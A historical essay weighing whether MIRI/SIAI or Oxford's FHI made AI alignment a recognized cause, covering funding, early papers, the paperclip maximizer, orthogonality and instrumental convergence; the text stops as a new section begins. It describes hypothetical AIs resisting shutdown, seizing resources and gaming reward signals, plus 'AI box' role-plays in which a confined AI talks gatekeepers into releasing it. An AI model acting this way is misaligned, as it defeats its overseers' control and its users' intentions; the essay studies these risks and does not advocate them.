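# Who made AI alignment a recognized cause: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI?

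## The two institutes and what the credit is for

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Earlier writers called it "Friendly AI" or "value alignment". The standard example is the "paperclip maximizer", which Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* traces to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a factory owner gives a very capable AI one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The owner wants a profit and assumes the AI will stop when nobody needs more paperclips and will leave the neighbours' houses alone, but mistakenly leaves all of this out of the goal. The AI follows the goal exactly as given. It keeps making paperclips, takes metal, energy and land wherever it can get them, and resists any attempt to turn it off, since it makes no paperclips while it is off.

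In 2000 almost nobody worked on this problem, although Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had written about controlling intelligent machines in the 1960s. Since then it has gained large funders, a research field and teams at the leading AI companies. Explanations of how that happened usually begin with one of two small organizations. One is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its best-known figure is the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran at Oxford University.

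### SIAI: from building an AI to making one safe

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded SIAI on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from about April 2001, Yudkowsky said that SIAI would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite and improve itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond human level. The word "Friendly" shows that SIAI considered safety from the start, but at the time it treated safety as one property of a machine it meant to build itself. In 2001 it began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build that machine.

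Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002. He decided that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have ended in disaster if they had worked at all, and that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He was describing his own conversion six years later, which is some reason for caution, but the cancellation of Flare in 2003 is consistent with his account.

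The official wording changed more slowly. The filings kept the original purpose until 2006. SIAI added the aim of fostering a research community in 2007, and of improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology in 2010. In 2013 the leading purpose finally became ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, whoever creates it, but that version still had a clause about building such a system "as necessary". When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed SIAI's staff in February 2011, they still spoke of laying the groundwork for a team that would build a friendly AI. They guessed that the project could cost several million dollars a year (Karnofsky 2011).

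SIAI changed its name because in December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate organization, Singularity University, and agreed to stop using the word "Singularity". Its announcement, MIRI (2013), also gave as a reason that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". SIAI had meanwhile handed its rationality courses to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. A month after the announcement, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described all these changes as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

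That description is hard to reconcile with the institute's current one. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's largest funder (and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025), studied the institute closely before making it a grant in 2016. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy agreed with the older description, writing that SIAI had mostly explained and publicized the problem for several years and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. Some research took place before then, and SIAI paid Yudkowsky through grants for work on AI from 2002 to 2005. Still, for the years before 2013, a case for SIAI has to rest mainly on its writing and recruiting.

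### FHI: from general risks to AI

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a technology author and donor, funded it through the Oxford school that then bore his name. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it is surprising the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer topics with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had neither.

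AI was not FHI's main subject in those years. Its first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011, and hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. SIAI therefore had a lead of about ten years as an organization working chiefly on AI, although Bostrom and others at FHI had been discussing the risk from AI for much of that time.

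Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Sandberg is blunter, and recalls a joke unit of effort, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small, already approved grant paid into FHI's account. The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes a university spokesperson, who said only that the decision followed a regular consideration of how best to organize research, and acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

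MIRI still operates and estimates its 2025 spending at about $7.1 million, but it has moved from research toward warning the public about the race to build superintelligence.

### How small they were

The best figures for SIAI and MIRI are in the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which start in 2010. For earlier years, the source is *SIAI—An Examination* by Reinhart (2011), an outsider who read the filings while deciding whether to donate. The FHI column comes from Sandberg, and the yearly averages are his totals divided by the number of years.

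| Period | SIAI / MIRI | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | $323,000 from three large donors in 2007 | Three salaried researchers besides Bostrom |
| 2010–2012 | Four full-time employees in February 2011; $645,000 spent in 2010 | About £190,000 a year from the Martin School (average for 2006–2012) |
| 2013–2016 | $0.7 million spent in 2013, $1.8 million in 2016 | About £400,000 a year from the Martin School (average for 2012–2014) |
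| 2017–2020 | $2.1 million spent in 2017, $7.7 million in 2020 | Open Philanthropy grants of £1.6 million (2017) and £13.3 million (2018); about 40 staff at the peak |

The SIAI headcount leaves out a handful of research fellows who worked for room and board, some of whom also received $1,500 a month. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the chief operating officer about $50,000. The staff told Karnofsky that $250,000 of the past year's income had come from the investor Peter Thiel. That is somewhere between a quarter and a half of the total, depending on whether one uses the 2010 filing or the staff's rough estimate. FHI also relied heavily on one funder, the Martin School, which supplied 60% of its money between 2005 and 2016. The main sums Sandberg lists for those years total only about £4.2 million.

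Different sources of money led the two institutes to different kinds of work. FHI's researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. SIAI's donors made no such demand, so Yudkowsky could write what he liked, but this left outsiders with little to judge him by. Karnofsky told SIAI in 2011 that he found its arguments interesting and had seen few conclusive answers to them. He also said that he saw few achievements he would call impressive, and that the people best placed to assess the arguments seemed mostly to ignore them.

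### What "recognized" means

A cause counts as recognized here when people outside its founding circle commit money and careers to it. Fame is a poor measure, since many people had already heard of killer robots in 1984. Dedicated grants, people who work on the problem full time, and safety teams in the companies that build AI are all fairly easy to observe.

Dedicated funding for AI safety grew quickly once it began. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, ran the first large grant round for AI safety, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from it. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI. The OpenAI grant was more than MIRI had spent in its history.

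People entered the field more slowly. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it made its first grant to MIRI partly because so few people or organizations worked full time on the risks of advanced AI. It is harder to date the start of safety teams at companies. According to Timelines, OpenAI's safety work picked up pace in 2016, and in 2021 a group that had left OpenAI started Anthropic, which the chronology lists as an AI safety organization. In 2024, FHI's closing statement said that leading AI laboratories and government agencies were pursuing topics once confined to the edge of a single philosophy department.

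By these signs, alignment was a fringe concern in 2011 and a recognized one by about 2018. Most of the grants were labeled "AI safety", which covers more than alignment, so the totals overstate how much went to alignment itself. The signs also measure attention to the problem, not progress toward solving it.

The following dates, from the two Timelines chronologies and from Sandberg, mark out the period in dispute.

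| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Yudkowsky publishes the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" |
| July 2000 | SIAI begins |
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes "Creating Friendly AI" |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2005 | FHI begins |
| May 2006 | SIAI holds the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford |
| November 2006 | The group blog Overcoming Bias begins, with FHI involved |
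| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, appears with a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI |
| January 2011 | FHI holds its first AI conference; Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind speaks |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his reasons for not recommending SIAI to donors |
| January 2013 | SIAI becomes MIRI |
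| 2014 | FLI begins; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | FLI holds its conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico |
| 2015 | OpenAI begins |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area; the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears |
| 2017 | FLI holds the Asilomar conference; Open Philanthropy makes its $30 million grant to OpenAI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes its £13.3 million grant to FHI |

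### Three kinds of credit

Much of the disagreement over who deserves the credit comes from people using the word for different things.

Credit for originating an idea goes to whoever stated it first or worked it out, even if nobody listened at the time.

Legitimating credit goes to whoever made an existing idea respectable to people who had ignored it. A university post or a well-reviewed book may matter more for this kind of credit than having the idea first.

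Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a contributor. If a donor would have heard the same argument from someone else a year later, whoever reached the donor first gets credit for speeding things up by about a year. This kind of credit matters most to people who want to repeat the success, and it is the hardest to establish, even without quantifying each party's share.

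A single organization can deserve more of one kind of credit than the other. On a 2016 page, Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with being among the first to set out the value alignment problem in great detail, and says MIRI had written about it in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. This supports crediting MIRI with originating at least the detailed version of the problem. But on the same page, Open Philanthropy says that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. So Open Philanthropy thought part of MIRI's contribution to getting the problem recognized had been negative, even though it was giving MIRI half a million dollars.

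FHI's claims are fairly modest. In its closing statement, FHI says it was "involved in the germination" of AI alignment, among other ideas, and Sandberg writes that for many of FHI's topics, associates outside the institute did "the lion's share of field building".

Some people mainly credit Yudkowsky and SIAI, for working out what the problem was and winning over many of the people who later funded and staffed the field, at a time when hardly anyone else was trying. Others mainly credit Bostrom and FHI, arguing that the idea remained marginal until Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, put it in a form that scientists, executives and large donors could take seriously. Still others think the two groups depended on each other too much for either to claim the credit, or that most of it belongs to other people and to the progress of AI itself.

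## The case for Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

People who give Yudkowsky and SIAI most of the credit argue mainly that they came first. In 2001, thirteen years before *Superintelligence*, SIAI published a study of nearly 280 pages on how to give a superintelligent machine good goals. Over the next decade it built up much of the readership from which the field later recruited. MIRI now describes itself as the first organization to work on aligning superintelligence "as a technical problem", and says it played a central role in building the field.

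Other people had worried about intelligent machines long before MIRI existed. Muehlhauser (2012), its director at the time, listed some of them. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress. Neither founded an organization to work on the problem.

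Yudkowsky did not see the problem at first either. According to MIRI, he and his co-founders started SIAI to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and he changed his mind about his own designs only in 2002. In a December 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, he recalled how mistaken he had once been about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. It is therefore safer to date SIAI's lead from its 2001 study than from its founding, which still leaves a lead of more than ten years.

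### The early papers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as a system advanced enough to make plans in the real world whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out safety measures that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they would stop working as the AI improved itself. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain it by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals, and because programmers might get those wrong, he wanted a design that would recover from their mistakes. According to Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the AI's main goal would be to become more friendly, and it would use Bayesian methods, which revise beliefs in light of evidence, to refine its idea of friendliness from experience.

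The study already contains a story similar to the paperclip maximizer. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky has an imagined skeptic tell the story, so it was probably already in circulation. He was hopeful, answering that everybody who hears the story knows at once that the AI has done something unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments might not need crude rules.

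By the time of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky was putting more weight on how the project could fail. He wrote that the designers have to keep the AI's goal stable while it rewrites its own code, choose something good for it to do, and find a kind of goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He called the last task the hard part and gave two examples of an AI pursuing a measurement instead of what the engineers wanted to measure. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI rewarded through a button that users press when it pleases them might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

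Most of the paper is about choosing something good for the AI to do. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, but only where those wishes agreed. A strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. Forbidding something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If human wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the AI should call a programmer or shut down. Burden et al. point out that he left open how much agreement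 is enough, and that he intended a design philosophy more than a blueprint.

Oxford University Press published two chapters by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had emailed drafts to eight mailing lists in June 2006, asking readers to report any gross mistakes. One chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, has little about AI and uses psychology experiments to explain why people might neglect extinction. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers a human extinction. They also find detailed stories too plausible. One group of professional analysts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations alone. Since humanity could die out in many ways, Yudkowsky expected people to underrate the total risk.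 A critic could use the same finding against any one detailed story of AI catastrophe.

In the draft of the other chapter, on AI itself, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that there were "no existing major works to cite". That was a little unfair to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested in 2001 that builders should hard-wire superintelligent machines to value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky criticized the suggestion in the chapter, and Hibbard objected. Yudkowsky replied that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his. The exchange supports the case for SIAI fairly well, since it suggests that few people had written about the problem. But an academic press published the chapter because Bostrom was co-editing a book for it.

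Yudkowsky's longest work of these years was a series of blog essays, the "Sequences", which he completed in April 2009. According to Timelines, he told the SL4 list in April 2003 that SIAI needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The essays probably grew out of that plan. They also exposed his views to argument, and in late 2008 he debated Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate at FHI, over how suddenly AI might overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

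### Why a capable machine need not share human values

In January 2009 Yudkowsky opened his essay *Value is Fragile* (reproduced on the site Read the Sequences) with the claim that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He said this claim relied on more of his blog writing than any other. The reasoning behind it appears in both the essay and the 2006 chapter.

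The argument starts from biology. A complicated organ or instinct needs many genes working together. If it needs ten, and only half the population has each one, then about one individual in a thousand has all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). Natural selection can hardly build a complicated trait unless nearly everyone already has most of the parts, which is why people in every known culture share the same basic emotions. This similarity also explains why people are bad at imagining minds without those emotions. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, and they could predict what that human would do by imagining themselves in the same position.

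An AI does not come from this process, so it won't necessarily have the same emotions. Yudkowsky imagines a huge map of possible minds with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and remarks that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and it doesn't determine what the goals are. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* gives the example of a superintelligence that could bake a cheesecake the size of a city. The future won't necessarily be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also need a motive for baking them. Someone who expects a superintelligence to cure diseases just because it could is overlooking the same need for a motive.

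An intelligent machine would judge any change to its goal by the goals it already had. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to adopt a better goal would count the paperclips each choice would produce, and would normally keep its goal. This is the reply to the common objection that a really intelligent machine would notice that its goal was worthless and change it. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the giant insect on old science-fiction magazine covers that carries off a woman in a torn dress. Even if the insect could re-engineer itself to like soft skin, as a defender of the artist might say, Yudkowsky argues that an insect that likes hard shells would not want to.

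Some values may be so useful that any successful mind would develop them, but Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is not one of them. An AI has to try new things to find out what works, but once it has explored enough, it does better by repeating the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake, beyond the amount that is useful. Yudkowsky calls value fragile because losing one part can ruin the whole. A mind with almost every human value except this desire for novelty, for example, might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

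The earlier steps of the argument are stronger than the last one. They give good reason to think that intelligence does not bring human values with it, so someone has to build them in. They do not show how hard that is, or how far the values of a system that learned from human writing would end up from ours. The claim about fragility also depends on the machine pursuing one fixed goal as far as it can. Burden et al. observe that humans do not obviously behave like that, and think it unclear whether generally intelligent AI would.

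### The 2014 agenda

MIRI eventually turned these worries into a list of research problems. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

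Correcting mistakes is harder than it sounds. Suppose the programmers install a shutdown button. An agent that assigns too little value to their pressing it will try to stop them, and one that assigns too much will try to make them press it. Burden et al. explain that making the agent indifferent does not work either, because it would then take large gambles and force a shutdown if they failed. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists a supporting paper on this problem, *Corrigibility*, which Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-wrote.

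Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory as well as testing because clever search processes find solutions that nobody expects. In one experiment, a program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for an advance like Claude Shannon's in 1950, when he described how a machine could in principle play chess by searching a tree of moves. Without that idea, Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess.

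The agenda is mixed evidence for SIAI's importance. MIRI released it on 23 December 2014, with the post *Our new technical research agenda overview*, ten days before the Puerto Rico conference opened. Researchers who became curious there could find a definition of the problem and a set of open questions. But the agenda came out after *Superintelligence*, and Soares and Fallenstein took their definition of "superintelligent" from Bostrom and referred readers to his chapters for much of the argument that there was a danger. The field kept the word "aligned", but its research became increasingly experimental.

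### How SIAI found its readers

At first, Yudkowsky's audience was a few mailing lists. He ran one for "Singularitarians" from March 1999, and SL4, which covered superintelligence and existential risk, followed in February 2000. In 2002 he began a series of "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. The first three gatekeepers let him out. The third, in 2005, was Carl Shulman, who later took part in the conversations about AI risk that MIRI's staff published in 2021.

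SIAI held the Singularity Summit for a wider public every year from 2006 to 2012, with talks on robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. Joshua Fox, who praised SIAI's decision to sell the Summit, said it had always been off-topic. Even so, it may have had one large effect. Timelines quotes a judgment that the Summit played "a key causal role" in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in the subject and in the creation of FLI, though this would carry more weight if the words were Tegmark's own.

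LessWrong, which grew out of a blog with FHI's backing, was more useful for recruiting. SIAI reported in 2009 that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had discovered the institute there. In February 2010, Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero investigates magic as a scientist would. According to Timelines, several of MIRI's larger donors first encountered the institute through it.

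Yudkowsky spent so much effort on readers because he thought the builders of an AI had to work with enough concern from the start. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. If he was right, finding people who took the danger seriously was part of solving the problem, not just publicity.

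One recruit, Nate Soares, rose quickly. He was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI announced him as a new employee in March 2014, he was first author of its agenda that December, and he became executive director in June 2015. But examples like this don't show how many people SIAI brought in. Its statement about its fellows concerns one small program, and "several" donors could mean three or four.

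### Who was first, and who was convinced

One objection to this case comes from Arbital, an online reference work for which MIRI paid Yudkowsky in 2016 to write about alignment. Arbital's *Nick Bostrom* names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the field's cofounders. According to the page, Bostrom published a paper in 1999, two years before Yudkowsky entered the field, that singled out the values of a superintelligence as critical. Yudkowsky has sometimes said, according to the same page, that Bostrom should therefore receive credit for inventing the concept of Friendly AI.

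The concession is more convincing than the dates. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence in 1996 and helped found SIAI in 2000, so 2001 makes sense as his starting point only if one counts from his work on Friendly AI. Arbital does not name Bostrom's 1999 paper, and none of Bostrom's best-known early papers on the subject has that date. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is mainly about when such machines might arrive, while his warnings about giving them the wrong goals are in *Existential Risks* (2002) and the 2003 paper on AI ethics. Arbital may mean a less familiar piece. If so, Bostrom has the better claim to have raised the question, and Yudkowsky to have made the first long attempt at answering it.

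Critics can also point out that SIAI won over few academics. The endorsements at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* came from K. Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute, and Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of an AI company, who later became SIAI's director of research. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 introduced him as an example of smart people who believe "things I find preposterous". In 2012, Karnofsky publicly declined to recommend SIAI to donors.

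SIAI's defenders reply that a group can influence people who would never endorse it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* first mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009. This was not an endorsement of SIAI, but it introduced AI students to the idea almost five years before *Superintelligence*. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, has cited MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk. In a 2023 tweet, Sam Altman of OpenAI credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in building advanced AI, an influence Yudkowsky did not want.

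This reply is reasonable, but it is easy to take too far. If both praise and silence count as evidence of SIAI's influence, nothing could count as evidence against it. The case is strongest where people like Tallinn have named the institute as a source of their views, and weaker where it relies on SIAI's own account of its influence.

### MIRI's view of its record

MIRI claims a central role in building the field but says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Its leaders became pessimistic about their research in 2020. Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He expected policy and communications to take priority over research.

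Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and that the world can still prevent this by not building one. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke were among those who endorsed it, a kind of support that SIAI lacked in 2001. MIRI acknowledges that journalists were often polarized, and reports that some members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking.

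MIRI does not treat the growth of the field as success. The field now has large funders and company safety teams, but those companies are also racing to build the machines Yudkowsky wanted to make safe. MIRI now supports only a little alignment research.

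## The case for Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

People who give Bostrom and FHI most of the credit can accept that Yudkowsky worked on the problem earlier and at greater length, but they care more about who heard the argument. In their account, the worry about superintelligent machines circulated for years on mailing lists and blogs, among people most academics had never heard of. Then Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, set it out in a refereed journal and in a book from Oxford University Press, which let scientists, donors and officials take up the argument without joining the subculture it came from. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, counts superintelligent AI among the ideas that FHI's researchers brought to bestseller lists, serious academic study and the headquarters of the United Nations. Ough, a journalist, visited FHI in the mid-2010s and now describes his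 younger self as breathless about it.

Bostrom and the institute deserve credit mainly for making AI alignment a respectable subject. But Bostrom also has some claim to the ideas, because his earliest papers on the subject predate SIAI.

### The papers of 1998 and 2003

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to getting on with others. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and cannot, for example, hold a conversation.

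He wrote the paper in 1997, and most of it estimates when computers could match a brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each. Each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and Bostrom allowed five bits per signal. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by calculating how much computing it would take to do what the retina does and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

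The lower end of the hardware forecast held up. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had already passed Moravec's figure. He was less sure about the software, and called his estimate of fifteen years for the necessary neuroscience "a wild guess". By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence before 2033 at less than 50%.

Bostrom discussed alignment in one short passage. He asked whether programmers could arrange a superintelligence's motives to guarantee that it would not harm humans, called this a contentious topic and did not pursue it. He added that people would probably build such machines even without a guarantee, because profit, curiosity and military advantage would be too tempting. So he had seen the problem three years before SIAI existed but had not tried to solve it.

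In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip example, Bostrom reasoned that the first superintelligence would probably have no rival, so humanity's whole future might depend on the top-level goal its designers chose. He thought this goal should be friendliness, and cited Yudkowsky for the idea. He added that the designers might not need to spell the goal out in full, because they could ask the machine to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky published a far more developed proposal along these lines, "coherent extrapolated volition", the following year.

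Bostrom also described failures less obvious than the paperclips. The creators might build the machine to serve only themselves. Or it might create a world that looks desirable today but turns out to be a "false utopia", in which people have permanently lost something essential.

In the paper's last sentence, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", which may surprise readers who know his later warnings. He reasoned that humanity also faced other dangers, especially weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, and that a friendly superintelligence could protect against them. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. SIAI was still planning to build a superintelligence itself in 2003, so neither it nor Bostrom was asking anyone to slow down.

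The paper is only a few pages long, and Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch". Compared with SIAI's study of nearly 280 pages, it does not show that he was the one who had worked out the problem. The case for Bostrom depends much more on what he published from 2012 onward.

### The two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, named and carefully defined two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

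Much of this is familiar from Yudkowsky, and Bostrom even quotes his passage about the giant insect on the magazine cover. But Bostrom also answers an objection that a philosopher would raise, which is that there may be moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and so be moved to act well. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

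Bostrom also borrows an example from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis. This sensibly avoids the dispute, since a machine's power to change the world depends on how well it plans, whether or not its preferences count as rational.

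For the second thesis, he lists five intermediate goals and says when each might not apply.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working toward its goal | The agent can leave behind copies with the same goal |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones | Others will make a deal only if the agent changes its goals so that it will keep its word |
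| Cognitive enhancement | A more intelligent agent makes better decisions | The agent can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The agent gets more out of the same resources | Developing the technology costs more than it would bring in |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computers are useful for almost anything | Rivals already hold what is within reach |

The last goal could apply even to a machine with a modest aim. Suppose an AI is designed to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside under the AI's goals, the AI has no reason to stop.

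Bostrom concludes that a machine built to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this brought it more digits. If it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, it would turn on people at once. In a note, he credits Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, with two pioneering papers on the idea behind instrumental convergence.

Sandberg gives these two theses as examples when he writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". "Formalized" is slightly generous, since the 2012 paper has no theorems or experiments and its definitions include phrases such as "more or less". Still, the paper stated its claims precisely enough for critics to attack a particular sentence, dealt with the obvious philosophical objections, and went through review by three anonymous referees, as few of SIAI's early writings had. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong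 of FHI published a separate paper defending the orthogonality thesis, so by then the discussion was taking place in journals.

### How one chapter became a book

The 2012 paper was a by-product of the book on existential risk whose AI chapter became *Superintelligence*. According to Sandberg, the chapter grew larger than planned because the problem proved much deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. FHI was meanwhile finishing its work on human enhancement, which its researchers had decided would probably matter little over the next few years compared with AI and global catastrophes.

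FHI gave an early manuscript of the book to attendees of its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, more than three years before publication. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts, and its members wrote their own papers alongside the book. In one, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether people could control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. FHI's two new safety researchers, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, joined while the book was still in progress. The Martin School gave FHI a second round of funding, for a program on the long-term effects of future technology.

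FHI also met AI researchers during these years. In December 2012 it held another AI conference, to coincide with an academic meeting in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad range of abilities that people have. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bostrom and a colleague mailed out copies.

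Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and warns that his history is his own perspective and not unbiased. The conferences, dates and hires he lists are easy enough to check, but his judgments of how much they mattered call for more caution.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom did not set out the book's main argument as a formal proof, but it has a clear structure, which the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* follows chapter by chapter. It runs roughly like this:

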